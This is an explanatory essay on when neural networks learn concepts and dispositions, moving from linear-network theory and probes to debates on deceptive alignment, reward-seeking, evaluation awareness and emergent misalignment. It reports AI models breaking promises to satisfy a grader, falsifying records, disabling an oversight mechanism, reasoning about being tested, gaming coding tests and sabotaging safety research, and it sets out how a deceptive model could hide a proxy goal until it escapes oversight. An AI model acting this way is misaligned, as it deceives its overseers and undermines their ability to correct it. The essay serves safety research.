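The direction becomes perfectly consistent if either the inputs or the correct outputs have no interaction. Labels that just state shape and colour meet this condition. The next word in a text is a much noisier target, so a language model is less likely to form perfectly consistent directions.

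In one of the paper's examples, $\nu_X=0.39$ and $\nu_Y=0.08$. The inputs have an abstraction of 0.44 and the correct outputs 0.85, and the hidden activity settles at 0.70, an angle of about 45° between the two steps. The starting weights do not affect this final value, but they determine how high the abstraction climbs first. If random starting weights pass on the geometry of the inputs, the solution gives:

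| Starting size of the shape part (h) | Highest abstraction during training |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | almost exactly 1 |

With the smallest starting weights, the abstraction stays above 0.99 for about 160 times as long as it took to reach that level. Anyone who stopped training in that period would think the direction would stay consistent permanently. A probe might also transfer better midway through training than at the end.

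The peak deserves some caution because it comes early, when the assumption about the output layer is least accurate. In simulations that trained both layers at the same rate, the abstraction at first differed from the simplified version and came close to it only later. Small convolutional networks trained on images of red and blue cubes and spheres provide better support. Their highest abstraction was lower when the starting weights were larger, although they did not satisfy the theory's assumptions.

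### Deeper layers

With more hidden layers, the correct outputs have more influence on the final direction. For $L$ hidden layers that stay balanced, the last one ends at

$$\nu = \nu_X^{1/(L+1)}\,\nu_Y^{L/(L+1)}.$$

In the same example, the final abstraction rises from 0.70 with one hidden layer to 0.76 with two and 0.83 with eight. As more layers are added, it approaches 0.85, the abstraction of the correct outputs. Depth helps here because the correct outputs are more abstract than the inputs, and it would hurt if they were less abstract.

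Within one network, abstraction also changes steadily from its value for the inputs to its value in the last hidden layer. Both predictions held in the convolutional networks: deeper ones ended with higher abstraction, and within each network abstraction was higher in later layers. A probe that fails in an early layer may therefore work in a later one.

### What nonlinear units change

The nonlinear networks that Yang and colleagues study have a single, extremely wide hidden layer. With erf units, which have an S-shaped response like tanh, the final abstraction is close to the linear prediction when the units operate in their nearly linear range and the penalty is weak enough.

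ReLU units make the result depend more on the inputs and less on the correct outputs. If the correct outputs contain no interaction, a linear network always ends with an abstraction of 1. In the case they solve, where shape and colour are equally strong, a ReLU network reaches 1 only if the interaction in the inputs is no stronger than the shape part. With a much stronger interaction, the abstraction approaches −1. They suggest that this dependence on inputs may be why ReLU-like units do well at predicting text, where no one can design clean targets, but they did not test this.

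Both kinds of unit also weaken the abstraction within a layer. If $\alpha$ is the abstraction of the weighted sums that enter the units, the abstraction of the activity that leaves them is $A\alpha$, with $A$ between 0 and 1. In a ReLU unit, this happens because the sum depends on colour as well as shape, so the same change of shape can have its full effect on the unit's output when the shapes are red but be partly cut off at zero when they are blue. If shape and colour are equally strong and nothing else varies, the formula for a wide ReLU layer gives a drop in abstraction from 1 to 0.47. Later weights can restore some of the alignment, so nonlinear networks need not end up with poor directions.

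The result suggests that removing the nonlinearity just before the point where a probe reads the activity can improve the probe. Yang and colleagues tried this in two transformers, replacing the nonlinear function in one block with a linear one and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. In DINOv3, an image model from Meta, the change improved or preserved the abstraction of shape in all 24 layers.

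An experiment on Gemma 4 E2B, a small language model from Google, covered 18 bilingual concepts, such as the step from an English word to its Spanish translation. Each concept had 80 word pairs, and abstraction was measured as the average cosine between the steps for different pairs. It rose for all 18 concepts, from 0.207 to 0.242 on average. The accuracy of probes trained on half the pairs and tested on the rest rose from 94.4% to 95.3%. Accuracy fell for only one concept, French–Spanish, from 85.0% to 83.8%.

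The gain is small, but it removes about a sixth of the errors without retraining. The proof does not cover networks with many layers or GELU, the nonlinear function in these models, so the experiments test an extension of the theory. They did not test concepts such as deception.

The probes were accurate even though the steps for individual pairs were poorly aligned. Averaging explains much of this. If 40 steps of equal length have an average cosine of 0.207 with one another, a new step of the same kind has a cosine of about 0.43 with their average. Training a probe on many contexts can therefore compensate for much of the inconsistency between individual steps.

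### Truth as a test case

Probes can often separate true statements from false ones along a direction in a language model's activations. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) ask why a model trained only to predict text would form such a direction. They propose that false statements tend to occur near other false statements, so a model that detects one falsehood can better predict what follows.

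The evidence from real text is limited. In a collection of 2,913 news articles, 2.1% of the events with a definite label were labeled false, and two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so a "false" event can come from a true report that something did not happen.

To test the mechanism, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a transformer with one attention layer on sequences of four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute. In 99% of the sequences both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. The model memorized the facts within about 1,000 batches, but at that stage it still assigned a high probability to the correct second attribute after a false statement, even though the second attribute was random in those sequences.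 A direction that separated true from false appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches. At roughly the same time, the model learned to lower that probability after a false statement.

The direction arises because the model compares the attribute it has memorized with the one in the sequence. In a true sequence the two largely cancel, which leaves a shorter activity vector than in a false one. The model then normalizes the vector, rescaling it to a standard length. This scales up the vector's other components more in true sequences than in false ones, so a probe can read truth along a fixed direction. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that, in a simplified version of the model without normalization, no linear probe can separate true and false sequences at the attribute.

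The direction appeared later when false sequences were rarer, but it still appeared when they made up only 0.1% of the data. No formula predicts this timing. The direction's location also varied. In four of five runs with three layers, the model encoded truth at the first attribute and then copied it to the next subject. The one-layer model computes it directly at the next subject.

Small transformers with ordinary feedforward layers also memorized first and encoded truth later when trained on sentences about real facts. Each model was trained on only one type of fact, such as where people work, so the experiment does not show that a general truth direction formed.

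In Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, probes on the middle and late layers were over 95% accurate at separating true from false statements about the languages people speak. Putting two false sentences before a question, instead of two true ones, made the correct answer about 4.6 times less likely. Steering the model along the truth direction made the correct answer more likely again, so the direction affects the model's output.

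The phases overlapped in Pythia-6.9B. Ravfogel and colleagues gave its snapshots a statement to complete after a series of true or false ones, and trained probes to tell which kind of series it was:

| Training step | Statements completed correctly | Probe score (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.67 |
| 40,000 | 73% | 0.76 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

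In Pythia, the probe improved while the model was still learning facts, and the signal built up over many layers with no sign that normalization caused it. The small transformer therefore shows one way a truth direction can form, but Pythia's probably formed differently.

For individual types of fact, counting how often subjects and answers occur together in the training data comes closer to predicting when a linear representation forms. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for linear maps that turn a model's representation of a subject, such as France, into its representation of the answer, such as Paris. Reliable maps formed consistently once the subjects and answers had occurred together about 1,000 times on average in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo-1B. They could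 compare snapshots from training for the OLMo models, and there it did not matter whether training reached this count early or late. The thresholds are empirical, come from only three models and concern maps from subjects to answers rather than concept directions.

### What a failed probe shows

A probe that performs at chance on an early snapshot cannot serve as a monitor at that point, but the model may still have the knowledge. The small transformer had learned over 99% of its facts thousands of batches before a probe could read truth from its activity.

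A model can also have an ability that doesn't show up in the direction found by one probe or in the model's ordinary outputs. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained small image generators on large red, large blue and small red circles. By changing the generators' internal activity, they could get small blue circles much earlier in training than they could with a prompt.

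When a probe fails in one context, retraining it on examples from that context can show whether the information was there along a different direction. The probe also needs retraining for each snapshot, because feature directions in Pythia before step 1,000 were nearly at right angles to the later ones. Other layers and token positions are worth trying too, as the copying in the three-layer transformers shows. If the probe still fails after all these checks, with plenty of examples, and steering and varied prompts also reveal no sign of the concept, the failure is much stronger evidence that the model lacks it.

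A probe can succeed before the network has learned anything. In the eight-item dataset, the random starting weights keep the inputs distinct, so a probe trained on every item can already separate males from females. Researchers can train a second probe on an untrained copy of the network and compare the two to see how much of the first probe's accuracy comes from the network's learning.

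## Why the order of learning matters to arguments about deceptive alignment

In 2023, David Wheaton argued that advanced AI is very unlikely to become deceptively aligned, meaning that it behaves in the way training rewards in order to protect a different goal. Wheaton reasoned that training will probably teach a model what its developers want before the model has long-term goals of its own to protect. Like the theory of deep linear networks, this argument concerns the order of learning. But the theory covers only concepts, while Wheaton's argument also depends on when goals appear, and goals are dispositions rather than concepts.

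### Concepts and dispositions

A model has a concept of honesty if its internal activity distinguishes honest statements from dishonest ones. It has a disposition to be honest if it has a stable tendency to tell the truth in many situations, including those where lying would benefit it. A skilled liar needs the concept as much as an honest person does. Similarly, *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) argues that a model that only pretends to share its developers' values has to represent honesty and human values in detail, just as a sincere one does. Finding these concepts with a probe therefore doesn't show whether a model is sincere.

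A disposition also differs from an ability. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that tries to prevent its own shutdown but doesn't know the right commands. Another model might succeed in preventing its shutdown when instructed to, but never try otherwise.

An experiment on OpenAI's model o3 shows how widely a model's concepts and dispositions can diverge. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took a snapshot of the model from late in a period of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs. This stage aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of the snapshot, each on a different set of invented documents about the grader, the automated process that scores the model's outputs. In one set, the grader rewarded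 finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty; the other set reversed these preferences.

Both copies then had to either keep an explicit promise or break it to finish a task. The copy that had learned the grader rewards finishing broke the promise 87% of the time, and the other copy broke it 9% of the time. The model's written reasoning often mentioned the conflict, so it had the concept of keeping a promise, but whether it kept one depended on what it had learned about the grader.

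### Wheaton's argument

In the usual account of deceptive alignment, a model first picks up a proxy, a goal that resembles the intended one but differs from it. Later it works out that it is in training, and that training will change its goal if it openly acts on it. It therefore behaves as its developers want until it can escape their oversight. Wheaton lists four properties that such a model needs:

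| Property | Why deceptive alignment needs it |
|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Without a goal, the model has nothing to protect. |
| Long-term goals | Playing along pays off only after the current training episode, such as a conversation or a game. |
| A concept of the training goal | The model has to know what to imitate. |
| Situational awareness | The model has to know that it is in training and that its actions affect how its weights change. |

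Wheaton assumes that a language model is first pretrained to predict text and then fine-tuned on human feedback. The goal of training is for the model to follow instructions within ethical limits. Pretraining on most of the internet should give the model good concepts of following instructions and of ethics before fine-tuning starts.

According to Wheaton, pretraining should not give the model long-term goals, because the loss for each word is calculated separately. The model gains nothing by predicting one word badly in order to do better later. Pretraining should not produce situational awareness either, since most text contains no information about the model's own situation.

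Wheaton also argues that situational awareness and long-term goals each contribute to deception only if the model already has the other. While it has neither, a small increase in just one brings no benefit, so gradient descent doesn't push towards it. The two-weight copying network has the same problem when both weights are zero, yet it learns after a long wait if they start at tiny nonzero values. Two properties that are useful only together might therefore still appear, but late, and either could appear sooner if it is useful for something else.

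Fine-tuning then makes the model goal-directed. Wheaton argues that the training goal is by then the easiest to learn, because the model already has a concept of it but would have to build and maintain a proxy separately. Training also corrects a proxy if, on some examples, a model openly pursuing it would act differently from one pursuing the training goal. Wheaton thinks anyone who expects deceptive alignment must accept that such examples exist, because without them the model would have no reason to deceive.

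The argument can still work if the model learns a proxy first. If the model understands the training goal long before it has long-term goals, it has no motive to hide the proxy in the meantime, and training can correct it. Wheaton expects long-term goals to come late because gradient descent improves performance on the current batch of examples and so does not favour sacrifices for later episodes, and because developers will start with short tasks, which are easier to train on.

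The order of learning is therefore dangerous only if the model acquires a proxy goal before it learns the concept of the training goal, and develops long-term goals and situational awareness before it learns that concept or at about the same time. Wheaton considered this unlikely enough to put the probability of deceptive alignment in transformative AI below 1%. Carlsmith put the probability of something similar at about 25%, but for a model somewhat better than humans that is already goal-directed and situationally aware, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

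### From a concept to a goal

Critics pointed out that a model could represent the training goal perfectly in the part that predicts the world and still choose its actions by some other standard. Wheaton replied that training would penalise the other standard on examples that exposed the difference, and gradient descent would adjust the weights until the model pursued the training goal. Wheaton also expected a network's later layers to form decisions from concepts that earlier layers had already computed, so a goal would use the model's existing concepts.

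Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, had already considered this step in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, and was much more worried about it. He agrees that knowledge of the world probably comes before an accurate goal, because rough proxies for that goal are easy to find, most early improvement comes from understanding the world, and developers use far more computing power for pretraining than for fine-tuning. At some point, the model has learned more about the training goal than its proxies reflect, and it would perform better if it used this knowledge. It can do so by adopting the training goal or by pursuing it as a means to some other end.

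Hubinger thinks adopting the training goal is difficult because the model has to identify exactly the right thing. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees will usually follow its mother, but it may follow a person instead. A model might similarly learn to do whatever one particular person says, and training would have to correct many such mistakes. Carlsmith adds that so many long-term goals would motivate good behaviour in training that one of them may be close to whatever goal the model already has.

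Carlsmith also gives a reason to side with Wheaton here. Each small step of gradient descent has to improve the model's performance. A slightly longer-term goal may bring none of the benefits of deception, in which case no series of small improvements leads from "collect gold coins in this episode" to "collect gold coins for all time", even though the two goals differ by only a few words in English.

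Wheaton and Hubinger thus largely agree that the model learns the concept early, but disagree about what gradient descent does with it. Even knowing exactly when a model learns each concept would not settle that disagreement.

### When the concept is incomplete

A model's concept of the training goal will be rough at first. One critic suggested that the model might form a goal around this rough concept and keep that goal even after it came to understand the training goal precisely. It would then have two separate concepts and a motive to hide the difference.

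Wheaton answered that a model whose goal is its best current idea of the training goal cannot be deceptive, because it doesn't know that its goal differs from the training goal. When the idea leads to a mistake, the easiest correction is to improve the idea, which also improves the goal. But a model whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible has a goal separate from its idea of the training goal, so it can start pretending even if that idea is still rough.

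The disagreement is about whether a goal stays attached to a concept while the concept changes. Neither side offered experiments on this. The race between pathways in gated networks gives some reason to doubt that training will always finish the correction, because a rough solution that removes most of the error leaves little gradient for improving it. Hubinger describes the same problem in a video game where the coin is always at the right edge of the screen. A model that heads for the edge does as well as one whose goal is the coin. Moving the coin exposes the difference, but developers have to think of doing so, and Carlsmith doubts that they will think of every proxy that matters.

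### The goal that training rewards

In Wheaton's argument, the training goal is the one developers intend, but training reinforces whatever gets a high score. Human raters have biases, so they will sometimes reward a model for flattering them or telling them falsehoods. A model that understands this well could make high ratings its goal. Learning concepts in a different order would not help, because the model's goal would be based on an accurate concept of what training rewards.

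Wheaton calls such models direct reward optimizers and leaves them out of the argument. This is consistent, because a model that optimizes only for reward has no hidden long-term goal to protect. The exclusion also means the estimate of below 1% covers only one form of misalignment.

The o3 experiment suggests that the omission matters. In an earlier snapshot from the same run, the two copies broke their promise 40% and 24% of the time. With further training, the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code, on 14 sets of coding tasks. The later snapshot followed the grader's preference over a user's or developer's more often than the earlier one did. The model's choices changed much less when the documents described a conflict between two other parties.

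The model could distinguish what the developers wanted from what the grader rewarded, but it still drifted towards the grader. However, Wheaton assumed training that rewards ethical behaviour, which this run did not include. The experiment also can't distinguish a model that seeks reward for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect another goal, since both would follow the grader.

### Whether the path matters

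The order of learning affects the final model only if early training has lasting effects. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) calls training path-dependent if its details strongly affect how the final model behaves, especially in situations unlike those in training. A model that adopts the training goal early is likely to keep it if path dependence is high, but when path dependence is low, similar training runs produce similar final models, whatever they learned first.

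In the second case, an early good goal offers little protection. Carlsmith describes how a general preference for simple goals could slowly turn a model that merely seeks reward into a deceptive one. The change could also go the other way, because a deceptive model needs extra reasoning to plan its deception, and training might remove that reasoning. The outcome would then depend on which final model training favours. Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning outweighs any gain in simplicity.

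Path dependence therefore supports both Wheaton's reassurance and the usual fear, because if early goals last, a model could keep either a valuable good goal or a dangerous proxy. Carlsmith suspects that the path does matter, and thinks deceptive alignment is more likely if it does.

In deep linear networks, the order of learning doesn't always affect the final result. Gradient descent and the simplified Muon learn the four living things in opposite orders but end with the same table of properties. But in the task with seven input and seven output sources, they disagreed on the untrained pairs. Such disagreements matter to arguments about deceptive alignment because a deceptive model and an aligned one behave alike in training.

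The evidence on path dependence in larger networks is mixed. Hubinger cites repeated fine-tunings of the language model BERT on the same data, which sometimes behaved very differently on new tasks, and reinforcement learning runs that succeeded or failed by chance. But networks that grok an arithmetic task reliably end up with the exact solution. Chris Mingard and colleagues also estimated that gradient descent is about as likely to arrive at a particular function as drawing random starting weights until some fit the data. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence in 2022.

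These studies do not all test the same thing. Carlsmith distinguishes sensitivity to random starting weights from the need to build a model's properties in a certain order. For example, evolution may have failed to produce animals with wheels because no series of useful small steps leads to a wheel, and that could be true no matter how many times evolution started over. *Same features, different encodings* (2025) compares grokking with steady learning on three small tasks and finds a result between identical and entirely different solutions, in which the features are the same but are encoded differently.

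The answer also affects whether developers can usefully check a model's dispositions halfway through training. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) tracked several models' tendency to give in to pressure from users. Some models gave in often during pretraining, but on changing sets of questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means a pattern identical to the final model's, pretraining snapshots scored at most 0.15. The final pattern formed in post-training. A check during pretraining could have found the disposition, but not which questions the final model would give in on.

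### When situational awareness arises

In Wheaton's argument, a model becomes situationally aware after pretraining. Carlsmith is less sure, and separates two kinds of information that a model needs to be situationally aware. General information covers how the world works, including how developers train language models. Self-locating information is the knowledge that it is itself one of these models, in a particular training run at a particular company.

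Pretraining clearly supplies general information, since the internet is full of text about machine learning. But predicting text may not require a model to have a concept of itself. Carlsmith expects models that do useful work to have self-locating information, since an assistant that answers someone's emails has to know whose emails they are, what day it is and what it can do. Coding may require less of this information. But after pretraining, a capable model may be so close to situational awareness that developers have little time to shape its goals before it gets there.

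Wheaton argues that a model could still lack long-term goals even if it did become situationally aware in pretraining. Such a model would surely also understand that its task is to predict the next word, and this goal is so simple that training could give it to the model directly.

Researchers have since looked for one part of situational awareness, the ability to recognise a test, at different stages of training. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They checked whether the probe could distinguish ordinary conversations from questions in a standard honesty test. In six models, the probe scored above 0.7 at the best layer, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

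Two of the models, Olmo3-7B and Olmo3-32B, had snapshots from several stages of training. The probe already worked to some extent after pretraining and improved with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. The probe's direction also changed during fine-tuning, ending at a cosine similarity of 0.72 to the original direction in the 7B model and 0.83 in the 32B model, and then stayed almost fixed.

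Heidari and colleagues also had another language model look for signs of test awareness in the models' written responses to the honesty test:

| Training stage | Olmo3-7B | Olmo3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| Training on preferences between answers | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Training for reasoning | 3.2% | 6.1% |

Most of these signs were weak or ambiguous. The probe's score for a prompt also barely predicted whether the model would mention a test in its response. Steering models towards the test side of the direction made them mention tests more often, and this effect grew with each training stage.

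This is evidence that models learn to distinguish test-like prompts from ordinary ones during pretraining, and that later training strengthens this distinction and connects it to what they write. It is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because a benchmark question differs from a casual conversation in many ways, and a model could detect those differences without representing that it is itself being tested.

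Reinforcement learning can also increase how often a model reasons about being tested. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in the OpenAI report *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied the same kind of o3 training as the promise experiment. On alignment tests, the share of responses in which the model's reasoning mentioned alignment testing rose from 2% to 20.6% over part of the run. This happened before any safety training, and the training itself included no alignment tests. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero, although the model reasoned more about how its work would be graded.

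Longer reasoning does not fully explain the increase in reasoning about evaluation, because the increase also occurred in a task where the length hardly changed. In another task, the researchers told the model that it was being evaluated. Its reasoning about the evaluation increased over training when they said that a high score would block its deployment, but not when they said that a low score would. At least part of the increase therefore came from a growing tendency to use knowledge about tests when it affected the outcome, and the model may have had that knowledge since pretraining.

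In this run, reasoning about tests and graders became common before alignment training began. Carlsmith had recommended the opposite order, in which developers shape a model's goals before it can work out what training rewards. Alignment training still changed the model's behaviour. In a task that tempted it to falsify records, the model did so 95.2% of the time before this training and 0.7% after. Reasoning about oversight or grading fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet say whether the model had learned better motives or had stopped writing this reasoning down.

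*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls the evidence for situational awareness conflicted, and rates situational awareness as weakly implausible in the models studied. A model may recognise a public test because it has memorised it, or describe its own behaviour by repeating a learned type of answer. Some of the reviewed studies found that models failed tests of situational awareness outright, but those studies date from 2024 and 2025, and the problem has since become practical. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model's output too often stated that it was in a test.

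Wheaton's premise is therefore partly right. Pretraining alone has not been shown to produce full situational awareness, but it provides much of what a model needs for it, and ordinary training for capabilities can supply the rest without anyone intending it.

### What sceptics question

Summerfield and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, doubt that current methods can show whether models scheme, that is, covertly pursue goals their developers do not want. They compare research on scheming to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Trainers reported remarkable anecdotes, such as one about a chimpanzee that signed "water bird" when it saw a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every exchange with a chimpanzee called Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it.

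Summerfield and colleagues also argue that studies of scheming rely too much on anecdotes, lack proper control conditions and describe models in human terms without a clear theory. In one well-known experiment, researchers prompted a model to achieve its goal at all costs. The model sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism to do so, and the researchers called this scheming. But the model could equally have been obeying an extreme instruction, which would be little evidence of its own dispositions. Summerfield and colleagues want better experiments because they take the risk of scheming seriously.

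The o3 studies meet some of these requirements. They compare snapshots from one run and include control conditions. Højmark and colleagues also first checked their method on models whose goals they knew, and they used documents rather than prompts partly because a model might treat a preference stated in a prompt as a test. However, they acknowledge that they hand-picked their published examples of the model's reasoning.

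Another objection is that these studies may have found reflexes rather than flexible pursuit of reward. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* (2026) draws this distinction, where reflexes are habits that were rewarded in training and persist where they no longer are. For example, users find that a model may agree that they dislike one of its habits and then carry on with it. A model that was trying to please them, or even a grader, would adapt. If its misbehaviour consists of such reflexes, the model has no goal to protect and so lacks the first property on Wheaton's list.

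One of the metagaming researchers replied by pointing to the o3 experiment, where the model's behaviour changed with what it had learned about the grader. The critic accepted that models adapt to graders in some situations, but not that this explains their everyday behaviour. Højmark and colleagues also expect reward-seeking to depend on context. A model might follow simple habits in ordinary conversation and reason about graders in tasks that resemble its training.

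## Could a solvable theory predict when a disposition appears?

Wheaton and his critics disagreed about the order in which training gives a model concepts, goals and situational awareness, but none of them could calculate it. In a deep linear network, the timing of learning can be calculated from the mode strength, the starting strength and the learning rate. With a similar calculation for dispositions, such as a tendency to cheat or to give in to users, developers would know when to start checking for them. In the main studies of when dispositions appear, however, researchers observed the timing but did not predict it.

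### What a forecast would need

A forecast needs a measurable quantity that stands for the disposition. For a tendency to give in to users, this could be the share of answers a model abandons when a user objects without giving a reason.

Predicting when a disposition appears also requires knowing its strength in the training data. In the example of the four living things, this strength was a singular value of a table of items and properties. For a disposition such as giving in to users, the table might list kinds of situation against kinds of reply, but it is unclear which rows and columns would produce a mode that matches the disposition. Zhao and Thrampoulidis found that even simple groups of words, such as months, were spread over several modes.

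The prediction depends on the starting state, because earlier training can leave a disposition partly learned. It also depends on the optimizer, because networks learn modes in opposite orders under plain gradient descent and the simplified Muon. The training data must not change with the model's behaviour, because the formula assumes that the mode strength is constant.

| Requirement | Training on fixed examples | Reinforcement learning |
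|---|---|---|
| Measurable target | possible, but depends on the test | possible, but depends on the test |
| Strength in the data | measurable in principle | the data do not exist yet |
| Starting state | measurable | hard to measure if the behaviour is rare |
| Known optimizer | known, but often without a formula for the modes | the same, and the reward adds further settings |
| Fixed data | yes | no |

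### Why reinforcement learning is harder

Two formulas in Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), *Value Drifts*, show the difference between the two kinds of training. Let $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then minimize

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\ln \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right], \qquad L_{\text{RL}} = -\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right].$$

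$\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, $D$ for the dataset and $r$ for the reward. The second formula leaves out a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. In supervised fine-tuning, the responses come from a fixed dataset, but in reinforcement learning the model generates them. Each update then changes the data for the next one, so no one can compute the input-output correlation matrix in advance.

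A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose a model cheats on a task with probability $p$, which depends on a single weight $\theta$ through $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. If the training data consist of examples of cheating, gradient flow with learning rate $\eta$ gives $dp/dt = \eta\,p(1-p)^2$. If the model instead has to discover cheating, and cheating earns one more point of reward than an honest attempt, it gives $dp/dt = \eta\,p^2(1-p)^2$. The extra factor of $p$ appears because the model gets the reward for cheating only when it cheats. The time until it cheats on half its attempts, in units of $1/\eta$, is:

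| Starting probability of cheating | Learning from examples | Learning from reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7.9 | 1,013 |
| 0.01% | 10.2 | 10,017 |

A tenfold error in the starting probability changes the first date by about 30% and the second by a factor of ten. Very rare behaviour is also the hardest to measure before training.

Chance also makes the timing uncertain. A model that cheats once in 10,000 attempts will need 10,000 attempts on average to cheat for the first time. But there is a 10% chance that it happens within about 1,050 attempts, and a 10% chance that it takes more than 23,000. Two identical models could therefore start learning to cheat at very different times, even if a theory perfectly described everything after the first success.

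Researchers might still find a solvable model of this process. Simon and colleagues list reinforcement learning among the settings that future solvable models should cover.

### How errors in the inputs move the date

Even with fixed data and a perfectly accurate formula, a forecast is only as good as its inputs. The half-learning time is $(\tau/2s)\ln(s/u_0-1)$. For a trait with a strength of 1 and a starting strength of 0.001, an error of 20% in the estimated strength has this effect:

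| True strength | Half-learning time | Compared with the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.18τ | 21% later |
| 1 | 3.45τ | as predicted |
| 1.2 | 2.95τ | 14% earlier |

If the forecast is step 10,000, the trait could appear anywhere between about step 8,600 and step 12,100.

These estimates are too imprecise to order two similar traits. A trait with a strength of 0.9 should appear at 3.78τ, only 9% later than one with a strength of 1. If each estimate can be off by 20% in either direction, the strengths must differ by a factor of at least 1.5 before the order is certain.

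If the estimate of the starting strength is ten times too high or too low, the predicted date moves by another third. Combined with the 20% error in strength, this widens the range to between 1.99τ and 5.62τ. The starting strength is harder to estimate in a pretrained model, because the disposition may already be present in a form that the chosen test does not detect.

### Misalignment during narrow fine-tuning

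In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave violent and power-seeking answers to unrelated questions. This effect, in which narrow bad training produces broad bad behaviour, is called emergent misalignment. Later that year, Turner and colleagues reproduced it with a very small adapter and observed, but did not predict, a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour.

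Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested whether the transition has a reliable internal sign. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. Every five steps, they measured how sharply the adapter's weights changed direction. A spike around step 200 of the first phase did not recur in the later phases, and such spikes did not consistently match changes in behaviour.

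Rao and colleagues also found that one of their own results was misleading. Their model seemed to recover from misalignment after only 40 examples of safe advice, and it stayed aligned even when they trained it on risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, further risky training did make the model misaligned again. An apparent change in disposition can therefore depend on a superficial feature such as answer length.

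The measure can make a gradual change look abrupt. In this study, an answer counted as misaligned if another language model gave it less than 30 out of 100 for alignment and more than 50 for coherence. If the typical alignment score falls smoothly from 40 to 20, the share of misaligned answers can jump.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) provide the most detailed record of timing in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They fine-tuned 12 open models on 5,400 examples of insecure code, which took about 40 steps, and compared them with copies trained on secure code. The models completed 240 sentences, including one about what they would do to someone who had betrayed their trust. One model trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while its counterpart trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

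Each model went through training twice, with different random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices in a run). This table gives the last step at which a model was not yet significantly more misaligned than its secure-code copy:

| Model | Parameters | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 8 | 8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 24 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | no onset | 36 |
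| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | no onset | 28 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | no onset | 32 |

The remaining models never became significantly misaligned. For Qwen3-235B, changing only the seed made the last safe step come after half as much training. In three other models, the seed determined whether misalignment appeared at all. A forecast based only on the data and the model would predict the same timing for runs that differ only in their seed.

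By the last safe step, the models had learned 93% of the coding task on average. On a simple reading of "broad before fine", misalignment should have appeared first, since it is the broader pattern. This does not refute the linear theory, because no one measured the strength of either pattern and the models did not start from small random weights. But it shows that we cannot predict when a disposition will appear just from how broad it seems.

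Schreiber and Goldstein also found that larger models tended to become more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.67. A model's size therefore helps predict how misaligned it will become, but not when the misalignment will appear.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, came closer to a forecast. They recorded a model's internal activity on each test question before fine-tuning, and used it to predict how harmful the model's answers to that question would be afterwards. The predictions explained between 20% and 50% of the variation between questions. In most cases, misalignment also increased as the loss on the narrow training data fell, and this relationship held when the learning-rate schedule was changed. Neither finding predicts when during training misalignment will appear.

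### Misalignment when a model learns to cheat

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of models that learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning. For instance, the models could stop a program before any tests ran, so that it appeared to pass. These models also began to sabotage safety research and cooperate with malicious users, though no one had trained them to. The researchers found this by making the tasks easy to cheat on and observing what followed, without using the theory of learning dynamics.

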